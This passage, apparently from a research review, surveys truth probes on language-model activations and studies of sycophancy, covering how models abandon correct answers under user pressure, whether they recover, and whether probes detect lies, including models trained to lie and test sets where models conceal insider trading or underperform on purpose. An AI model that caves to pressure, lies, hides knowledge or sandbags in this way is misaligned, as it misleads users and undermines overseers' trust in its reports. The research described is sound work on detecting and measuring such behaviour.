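The difference of means and logistic regression can disagree when the activations contain a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to truth's. In an invented example with two-entry activations, three true statements have activations (3, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, −2), and three false ones have (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along the first entry. With the cut-off at zero, that direction misclassifies one true and one false statement. Logistic regression approaches the direction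 (1, −1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

Logistic regression classifies better here, but the direction it finds, (1, −1), mixes truth with the other feature. Truth adds 1 to the first entry and falsehood subtracts 1, while the other feature changes both entries equally, so pushing activations along (1, −1) would also alter the other feature. In real models, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other probes, and that altering activations along the difference-of-means directions affected the output more.

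The choice of method makes little difference for sorting statements. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using fifty labelled questions and five models of one to eight billion parameters, and found that the methods' accuracies were within 2.1 percentage points of each other.

The choice of which activations to subtract mattered much more. When they subtracted the activations for a question alone from those for the question with its correct answer, they got a very consistent direction, but it mostly captured the presence of an answer. It chose the right option on only 27.6 per cent of science exam questions with the model Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead raised this to 66.5 per cent.

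### A good ranking with a useless threshold

A probe labels a statement true when the statement's score is above a cut-off, normally zero, which corresponds to a probability of truth of one half. Suppose a probe labels plain statements perfectly, and a tester then uses it in a conversation with an insistent user. Three true statements score 3, 6 and 7, and three false ones score 2, 4 and 5. All six scores are above zero, so the probe labels all the statements true and is right about only half of them.

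The ranking is much better than that. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one true and one false statement. This proportion, 0.78, is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one. Chance gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks statements backwards. A new cut-off of 5.5 would classify five of the six statements correctly.

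The conversation can produce such a shift just by adding the same vector c to every activation. Every score then changes by w·c, so the order of the scores stays the same but the old cut-off is in the wrong place.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found much the same pattern in a sycophancy probe, which separates responses that defer to the user from ones that don't. They trained the probe on prompts where the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, then froze w and b and applied it to other kinds of influence. The figures are averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last two columns use questions from a dataset not used in training.

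| User's influence | Accuracy at old threshold (%) | AUROC | Accuracy, new dataset (%) | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 99.4 | 1.000 | 98.3 | 1.000 |
| Close paraphrase | 99.5 | 1.000 | 99.0 | 1.000 |
| Pushback after the model has answered | 50.8 | 0.786 | 50.3 | 0.820 |
| Disagreement with a stated reason | 51.8 | 0.752 | 52.0 | 0.800 |

Tests on paraphrases alone would have made this probe look almost perfect. Under pushback its verdicts were no more accurate than chance, although it still ranked most pairs correctly. A uniform shift in the scores can't explain all of this, because it would have left the AUROC at 1.000. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off at an AUROC of 0.786 would give only about 71 per cent accuracy. The researchers also supplied the responses instead of letting the model write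 them, so the table doesn't measure how well the probe detects capitulations that the model writes itself.

In the Canberra case, a tester can compare the scores of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" within the same conversation, so that any shift common to both cancels out. The tester can also add several undisputed truths and falsehoods to copies of the conversation and use their scores to set a new cut-off. Neither method works if the conversation has reversed the direction itself.

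### What the first probes had picked up

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on the activations for 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as animals and chemical elements. They tested each network on a subject it hadn't seen, with fairly impressive results. Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and fits a probe that makes

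(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

as small as possible. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Accuracy often exceeded 80 per cent, but it was only 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the one model they tested that had the same basic design as today's chatbots.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their supervised probes failed on negated sentences, and more training data helped little. At one layer, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on negated scientific facts only from 37.3 to 56.8 per cent. The unsupervised probes did no better than chance. At two of the three layers, they gave nearly 1 to sentences without "not" and nearly 0 to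 sentences with it, whether or not the sentences were true. This pattern satisfies both terms of the formula.

Later work explains part of the failure on negations. "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that has learned such associations will get negated sentences backwards. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers, the two directions were first at right angles and then aligned.

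*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts in layers 4 to 10. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Near-perfect accuracy on the training topic therefore doesn't show which layer to use, and a probe from the wrong layer may be measuring association rather than truth.

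Larger models also help, though not always enough. In the smallest of Marks and Tegmark's three models, the statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, the probe no longer gets the comparison backwards, but it is still close to guessing.

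### Whether probes know more than the model says

Early probes also seemed more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggested that models were concealing knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than direct questioning, by 62.5 to 61.8 per cent on general yes-or-no questions, 88.6 to 84.1 on science questions, and 71.0 to 50.4 on a set of true and false claims.

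Much of this advantage came from calibration. A well-calibrated source is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 per cent. The probes were close to this standard, while the model's answers were often confident and wrong. In many disagreements, the model was confident and the probe was unsure. On the general and science questions, the probe and the model were rarely both confident in opposite answers. These conflicts were more common in the set of claims, but the probe also made many errors there.

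The comparison also favoured the probes, which had been trained on many labelled examples while the models had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on the claims, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the general questions.

These models are small and old, and the proportions may be different now, but the same caution applies to a model under attack. If a probe gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 while the model firmly answers "Sydney", the probe hasn't uncovered a hidden belief. A probability of 0.98 would be much better evidence, if the probe is well calibrated in that kind of conversation. A two-way probe also must classify every statement as true or false, even one the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad,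 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes, combined with a method for quantifying its uncertainty.

### Truth and the things that go with it

Levinstein and Herrmann think probes have a more basic problem than negation. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose labels are certain, which excludes anything ambiguous or disputed. Among the sentences that remain, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, socially acceptable to assert, or believed by some particular person. A probe for any of these would do well on the same tests. The unsupervised method has the same weakness, because the probabilities that a sentence is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to one.

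If a probe tracks something that merely correlates with truth, an attack can bias its result in either direction, depending on the correlate. A probe that tracks what most texts contain will keep favouring Canberra after a forged page has convinced the model that Sydney is Australia's capital, so the tester will miss a real change of belief. If the probe instead tracks what the user believes, it will switch to Sydney when the user insists on it, even if the model still believes the capital is Canberra.

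Several controls rule out some of these alternatives. Testing a probe on held-out topics rules out features specific to one subject. Testing it on negated statements separates truth from association and from the probability of the text. For statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. They also report that probes trained on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claim generally did poorly at separating true statements from false ones. These controls don't rule out the possibility that a probe detects common belief, however, since people reject "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" about as widely as they accept that it does.

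A tester can check whether a probe tracks truth or the expected answer by using a prompt that calls for falsehoods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they went against what the user had asked for. With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the expected answer would be near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which fits neither. They may pick up a mixture of the two, or stop working under this unusual prompt.

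### How far truth probes carry over

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between many more kinds of truth than earlier studies had. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. The ethical set had 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each. They added existing tests in which models conceal insider trading, underperform on purpose or lie while playing a role.

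To test for sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any user opinion. They then asked again as an invented user, such as a Stanford physics professor, who had settled on a particular answer. The main model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, changed its answer to match the user's in 8.5 per cent of cases. They counted these as lies and paired each with a case where the same user endorsed the model's original answer.

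Logistic-regression probes at layer 33 had AUROCs above 0.95 on the type of material they were trained on, and they transferred well among the five types of truth. A probe trained on definitional truths, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes' AUROCs fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. A single probe trained on all of these cases did well on each of them, so some direction works for them all, but training on ordinary facts doesn't find it.

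Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its true belief, so on their reading the 0.55 means the probes missed lies. But a professor's considered opinion is evidence, so some of the changed answers may reflect a real change of belief, which a working truth probe should not flag.

In the paired design, the model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, but a probe trained on the pairs distinguishes the halves almost perfectly. The activations therefore differ depending on whether the model would have given the answer anyway. This difference could mean that the model still holds its original belief, or that it has adopted the new one with less confidence.

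Training after the initial text-prediction phase seems to increase the separation. In the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes for factual truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The two Qwen models tested showed this effect only with a stronger constraint on the size of the probe's weights.

The angle between two probes is a poor predictor of how well they transfer unless the researcher corrects for how much each dimension varies. Most of an activation's thousands of dimensions barely vary, yet they dominate the comparison. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each dimension by how much the test data varied along it. Their weighted similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, against 56 per cent for the ordinary measure. Armstrong and colleagues found that the probe directions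 for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to each other. Those angles alone are weak evidence that the model represents the three separately, but the science-question probe also failed on the misconceptions.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes on cases where a model gives in about a fact and tested them on cases where it gives up a neutral position to endorse a user's opinion. The AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe design that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

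Probes fail on models trained to lie, as well as in cases of sycophancy. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they output. Activation probes worked on ordinary models prompted to lie, and across 31 such models they worked better on the more capable ones. Their performance dropped sharply on the models trained to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on those models, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

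### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones might rely on information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, and he keeps buying the wrong shares. Similarly, training optimizes a probe to extract accurate labels, whether or not the model uses the information in the same way.

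A probe can also compute a truth value that the model never computed. If the activations record that a sentence mentions Toronto and Canada, a sufficiently powerful classifier could memorise which city-country pairs are correct and use that to classify the sentence. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they are less able to do this than a network with several layers, like Azaria and Mitchell's.

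Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of activations along their truth directions to test whether the model used the information their probes detected. The shifts made the model treat false statements in its prompt as true, and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the model uses that information, at least when it has to label simple statements.

Ying and colleagues had weaker results with factual questions. They shifted an 8-billion-parameter model's activations along various truth directions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the direction that worked across all kinds lowered it by 0.07, even though it was the best general detector. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect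 the model's output.

A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. Ying and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that each separated truth from falsehood across all the domains they tested, so changing one could leave the others intact for the model to use.

In the Canberra case, a tester could shift the activations along the probe's direction while the model books the diplomat's flight. If this changes the destination and equally large shifts in random directions don't, the model is probably using the information the probe detects.

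## Social pressure: whether the correct answer returns afterwards

When a model gives in to an insistent user, researchers can learn more by continuing the conversation, removing parts of it, and checking whether the correct answer comes back.

### How often models give in now

UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model changed correct answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement. That figure excludes the correct answers that models kept, so the share of all correct answers abandoned at the first objection could be lower.

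Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report gives no pushback results for individual models. He tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about false climate claims. None of them changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false, while the free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them when Illingworth posed as a climate scientist. The test is far too small to rank the three, but it suggests that models don't always give in at once.

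*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps up the pressure for much longer, up to 25 turns. Each of its 100 factual questions contains a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A second language model plays a user who is sure the assumption is true and writes a new objection to every reply. A model counts as having given in only if it states the assumption as a general truth in its own voice.

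| Model | Gave in within 5 turns (%) | Gave in within 25 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 |

These rates include two to eight questions per model on which the model never stated the correct position. Excluding them lowers the five-turn rates by up to about four points and the 25-turn rates by less than one. The style of pressure affects the rates more. When the simulated user followed a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on only 20 per cent of the questions within five turns.

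Which models give way most to pushback depends on what the user says. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays of short exchanges with eleven commercial models, comparing each line of pushback with an otherwise identical exchange that lacked it. On moral judgements, a user who asserted the opposite verdict raised GPT-5 mini's rate of reversal by 38.1 percentage points, while a user who mildly disputed its answer raised it by only 4.7. The same two kinds of pushback raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate by 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively.

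Some reversals are improvements. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually switched without writing out any working, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish corrections from new errors. Under pushback, the two small models tested in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) dropped 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their correct answers, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of cases.

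Tang and colleagues end each conversation as soon as the model gives in, so their results can't show whether it would have gone back to the correct answer. They report, though, that the models that resisted best were also more likely to recover after a partial concession. The two studies that continue the conversation past full agreement use open-weight models, most of them small.

### Following the conversation past the false answer

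Dutta and colleagues' protocol, Knowledge Answer Divergence, has four steps.

1. The model has to answer both the original question and an independent paraphrase correctly.
2. A user promotes a plausible wrong answer of the same type, such as another city, over as many as four turns. The user contradicts the model, asserts the wrong answer confidently, repeats it, and then appeals to an authority.
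3. The researchers save the conversation at the first turn in which the model explicitly adopts the wrong answer. If the model declines to answer or makes some other mistake, they don't count it.
4. They run the follow-up tests on separate copies. One test asks for the fact again straight away, and another asks in a fresh context. The rest test recognition of the answer, recall after three neutral exchanges, and a new paraphrase after five.

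The table shows results for eight models with one to nine billion parameters. The last two columns cover only the cases where the model had given in.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Then correct, history kept (%) | Then correct, fresh context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9 | 10.8 | 78.5 |
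| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 90.9 | 45.0 | 85.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5 | 100.0 | 87.1 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 51.7 | 83.3 | 91.1 |

Llama 3.2 3B and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, gave in almost equally often. When asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model returned to the right answer in all 62 cases, but the Llama model did so in only 24 of 300. Measuring only how often they gave in would miss this difference. In the Canberra example, the DeepSeek model would say "Sydney" to the insistent user and then answer "Canberra" to the next question, while the Llama model would usually fail to return to "Canberra".

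The two models were tested on different questions. Only 67 questions passed the first step for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, compared with 313 for Llama, so the DeepSeek model's high rates may partly reflect how well it had learned those few facts.

The fresh-context column is also below 100 per cent for every model, even though the weights had not changed. The fresh prompt adds an instruction to answer independently, and a small model can fail on a new wording of a question it got right twice. The right baseline for Llama's 8 per cent is therefore 89 per cent rather than 100.

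### Which part of the history matters

The prompts for the last two columns differ in their wording and in the conversation history they include. To separate these effects, Dutta and colleagues took 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had adopted the false answer to a question from another set. They ended every version of the conversation with the same question and the same instruction to disregard prior claims, kept the random seed fixed, and varied only what came before.

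| What stayed in the conversation | Correct answers (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 16 |
| Original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing (fresh context) | 41 |

The difference between 16 and 42 is far too large to be chance, so for this model the retained history suppresses the correct answer, even though the last instruction is to set earlier claims aside.

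In an earlier run, removing only the pressure gave 23 correct answers out of 46, compared with 7 for the full history and 42 for an empty one. This is odd, because the original question and the model's own correct answer remained, and they should have helped. The final instruction to "disregard prior claims" may have caused some of the failures, since a model could apply it to its own correct claim. But in the corrected run the count rose to 32, and the remaining difference from a fresh context could be chance (p = 0.112).

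The full-history count also more than doubled between the runs, from 7 to 16. The corrected run restored the original order of the output format and made other changes to the set-up, so these counts evidently depend on details unrelated to social pressure. The direction of the effect for Llama 3.2 3B was the same in both runs, but its size is uncertain.

For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the corrected run, the same comparisons showed no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, through hosting services. In 87 cases where these models had given in, they answered correctly 79 times with the history kept and 75 times in a fresh context. A fresh context brought them no general benefit because the correct answer had usually returned even with the history kept.

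A model that doesn't return to the correct answer may abstain or hedge rather than repeat the false one. In the earlier run, five models gave 126 answers with the full history in place, and 68 were correct. Of the other 58, 36 were abstentions or hedges, 20 endorsed the false answer, and two were something else. Scoring answers only as "correct" or "incorrect" would therefore make the pressure look more persuasive than it was.

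In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that a user can make a model drop a correct answer without suggesting another one. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. It lost 71 of those correct answers when the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, and 77 when the user stated a particular wrong answer. It lost only five when the user asked it to answer again and not to change its mind unless it was sure it had been wrong. The 71 losses can't show that the model had come to believe the user's answer, because the user hadn't given one.

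### How the wording changes recovery

The wording of the attack also affects whether a model recovers. When the user disagreed in ordinary terms instead of following Dutta and colleagues' standard script, Llama 3.2 3B returned to the correct answer in 32 of 47 cases with the history kept and 39 of 47 in a fresh context. This difference is 15 percentage points, compared with 81 under the standard script, so most of the apparent persistence in this model depends on a particular style of pressure.

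With the twelve alternative wordings, the rate at which Qwen 3.5 4B gave in ranged from 22.2 points below its rate for the single-turn standard contradiction to 8.3 points above it. The model also adopted the false answer 27.3 points more often when the user spread the pressure over several turns than when the same cues all arrived in the last turn. The other two models tested showed no clear difference between the two.

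Whether a model repeats a false answer afterwards depends heavily on how the conversation presents the claim. In 167 cases where a model had given in, Dutta and colleagues compared a history that asserted the claim with one that quoted it and labelled it as unverified. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases with the assertion and 13 with the quotation. Both versions contain the false answer, so the models weren't just copying the city or name that appeared above the question. But the label is also a warning, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of removing the assertion.

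### Measuring what remains after a reset

A model may return to the correct answer and still lean towards the false one. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measures this with multiple-choice questions. He borrows the term "hysteresis" from physics, where it describes an effect that outlasts its cause, and defines it as

Δ = p(w | after recovery) − p(w | clean).

Here w is the target answer, chosen in advance and kept the same for every model. In the pressured conversation, the user argues for w with increasing force, and then comes an operation meant to undo the pressure. Shnaidman takes the probability the model gives each option's letter and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. A Δ of zero means the model gives w the same probability as it would have without the pressure.

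He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Each model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic subjects. The seven models and two datasets make 14 combinations.

Qwen2.5-7B's results differed widely between two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, its average probability for the wrong answer was 0.081 in the clean conversation and 0.971 under strong pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the earlier preference, the probability fell to 0.343, so Δ was 0.262. On TruthfulQA, the same request lowered it from 0.926 to 0.107, only 0.011 above the clean level. A verbal reset can therefore remove almost all of the average effect of pressure, but testers can't rely on it to do so.

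Shnaidman uses a strict criterion for full recovery. A combination's average Δ must be within 0.025 of zero, and its accuracy can be no more than one percentage point below the clean level. The criterion also limits how far the model's confidence and its probability for the correct answer may move.

| Operation | What the model still has in context | Combinations restored (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| User asks it to ignore the earlier preference | Full history | 2 |
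| User admits the claim was wrong | Full history | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the pressure | Full history | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | Full history | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | Summary without the advocacy | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the factual task | Rebuilt task description | 12 |
| Truncation | No pressure turns | 14 |
| Fresh context | No earlier conversation | 14 |

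The first four operations, which add words to the conversation, rarely restore clean behaviour fully. The summaries do much better even though they keep part of the history. This is probably the more useful result for a working assistant, because deleting the whole history would also remove the user's legitimate instructions.

Shnaidman then removed the pressure in stages from five combinations that had shown a lot of hysteresis, keeping the reset request each time. The average Δ was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest turn, 0.278 without the strongest and medium turns, and 0.001 with no pressure. In these cases, even the user's weakest suggestion alone kept the model well away from its clean answer.

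Conversation length alone isn't responsible, since neutral conversations had almost no effect (Δ = −0.007). When Shnaidman reshuffled the options, the models chose the promoted answer's text under its new letter, so they weren't just repeating a letter. Conversations that contained the false claim without a user pressing it gave a Δ of 0.046 to 0.165, compared with 0.303 for user pressure. Mentioning the answer therefore accounts for part of the effect, perhaps as much as half.

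Unlike Dutta and colleagues, Shnaidman includes questions the model originally got wrong in his main measure. He separately reports how many answers were correct in the clean conversation but wrong after pressure and a reset. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro, these made up 21.6 per cent of all questions and 78.8 per cent of those it had answered correctly, which implies that it answered only about 27 per cent correctly to begin with. Its average Δ of 0.634 therefore comes mostly from questions where the pressure replaced one wrong answer with another, though its correct answers were hardly more likely to survive.

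### What trusted evidence restores

Shnaidman also left the whole history in place and added a block of trusted evidence. Across all 14 combinations, accuracy was 0.368 after an ordinary reset and 0.929 with the evidence. The share of questions on which the model ranked the promoted wrong answer first fell from 41.2 to 4.3 per cent. The earlier pressure evidently doesn't prevent the model from changing its answer again.

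But Shnaidman built the evidence automatically from the benchmark's reference material or correct answers, so the models could often have got the answer from the evidence instead of remembering it. The average Δ was −0.055, which means the models gave the wrong answer less probability than in the clean conversation, so the evidence did more than restore what they knew beforehand.

Tran's experiments with retrieved text support this reading. They used questions that models had answered wrongly twice, without any user suggesting an answer. One retrieved sentence corrected 67 to 76 per cent of these errors if it contained the right answer, and at most 12 per cent if it didn't. If a model has agreed that Australia's capital is Sydney, an official page that names Canberra should work well, but a page about Australian geography that never mentions the capital probably wouldn't.

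### What a fresh context can show

Deleting the conversation history restored clean behaviour in all 14 combinations. This was almost inevitable, because social pressure doesn't change the model's weights. The result confirms that the procedure works and that the conversation caused the whole effect, but it isn't evidence about what the model believed during the conversation.

A fresh context also restores the model's usual answer when that answer is wrong. Tran collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, giving the same answer when asked again. A fresh chat corrected none of them, and repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two. Telling the model the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing. In a larger set of 230 such errors, a fresh chat corrected about 5 per cent. When Dutta and colleagues' models recover the truth in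 a fresh context, it is because the first step of the protocol selected facts they already knew.

Asking again in a fresh context can also discard correct information from the user. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic policy for handling reversals. Whenever the model changes its answer, the policy asks the question twice in fresh contexts, in different words, and returns the answer only if the two agree. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set where the user's correction was right, it also reduced correct answers from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts no longer contained the correction.

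### Why lasting influence is not yet a changed belief

A model may keep giving the false answer after the pressure stops without believing it, for at least three reasons. It may still be deferring to a user whose preference is plain from the conversation, even if that user has since asked it to ignore the preference. It may be staying consistent with its own earlier replies. Or the repeated words may make the false answer more likely to be generated again. Δ would be positive in each of these cases, and also if the model had taken the user's insistence as evidence.

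Shnaidman acknowledges that his experiments don't separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the model's own earlier answers, since the conversation history contains both. Huang and Zhang's results suggest that a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones by themselves. They planted a moral verdict that the model seldom gives, presented it as the model's previous answer, and asked again without adding pressure. Averaged over nine models, the rate of return to the usual verdict was 53 per cent of the rate expected if the models had ignored the planted one. That figure is for bare verdicts, and it fell to about 40 per cent or less when the planted answer included a rationale. The model's verdicts on these cases already varied, so a planted answer may have less effect on a firmly known fact such as Australia's capital.

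The follow-up tests are also less independent than they look, because Dutta and colleagues vary the wording, the delay and the history but ask for the same fact each time. If Llama 3.2 3B repeats the false answer, that is a second stated answer influenced by the same conversation. They never ask about a consequence of the fact or set a task that depends on it, such as the flight booking.

A quick return to the correct answer is easier to interpret. R1-Distill-Qwen 7B returned to it in every case, with the user's claims and its own concession still in its context. Dutta and colleagues had switched off the model's written reasoning, so it didn't reach the answer by working through the question again. The effect of the pressure didn't last until the next question. The model may have conceded without believing the user's claims, or believed them only very briefly.

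Reading the activations doesn't automatically settle whether the model's belief changed, either. Tran trained a probe to separate a model's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, then kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model was sticking to. On held-out questions, the rise for repeated errors also appeared in Llama-3-8B but did not hold up in four other models. Before using such a probe after social pressure, a tester should check that it doesn't score a false answer higher just because the model has repeated it.

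## Social pressure: whether the model treats a user's claim as evidence

A model that switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney" because a user insists may be giving in without changing its belief, or it may have revised its belief. A user's claim is information, since people are right about many things that a model gets wrong, and a model that ignored them would miss chances to correct itself.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision that a claim warrants:

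odds after the claim = odds before × p(claim if true) / p(claim if false).

Suppose a model puts the odds at 99 to 1 that Australia's capital is Canberra rather than Sydney, and a user says it is Sydney. Suppose also that users are three times as likely to make such a claim when it is true as when it is false (both numbers are invented). The odds should fall to 33 to 1, so the model should still answer "Canberra". If the question is obscure and the model favors its own answer by only 2 to 1, the same kind of claim puts the user's answer ahead by 3 to 2, and the model should switch.

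A model can also get this calculation wrong by counting every repetition as fresh evidence. Five repetitions would then multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and the model would consider Sydney the more likely answer, although the user had added nothing since the first message. The model would be sycophantic, because it moved further than the evidence warranted, but its belief would have changed too. Showing that a model is sycophantic therefore doesn't show that it is only saying what the user wants to hear.

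Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule this way, as a standard for how much a model should update, not as a description of how models work. They judge a revision by the evidence available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true.

### The approval account and when sycophancy appears

The older explanation attributes sycophancy to training. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model rates highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, whose work Shapira and colleagues summarise, found that both people and preference models give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. Training then rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

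This account suggests a model that knows the right answer and agrees with the user to please them, but it is also consistent with a model whose belief changes. Rewarding agreement could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight when it works out the answer.

If training on approval creates sycophancy, models that haven't had this training shouldn't show it. Early results conflicted. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models trained only to predict text already agreed with users' stated opinions, but a later rerun on OpenAI's models found little or no such agreement before the later training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that the studies had measured two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from text prediction through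 to release, and defined

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer),
push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

In the Canberra example, the gap starts at log 99, or 4.6, and the user's claim warrants a push of log 3, or 1.1. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that rarely changes its answer may be discounting the user's claim, or it may have started with a large gap. Later training widened the typical gap by a factor of about two to twenty, so the finished models changed their answers less often, though users' claims may not have pushed them any less.

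When the suggestion came in the same message as the question, models trained only to predict text were already affected by who made it. A professor's statement changed their answers more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each pair of an early model and its finished version, on four datasets, and the same source had the stronger effect on both models in 196 of 200 cases. Approval training can't have created this ranking of sources, because the early models showed it before that training began.

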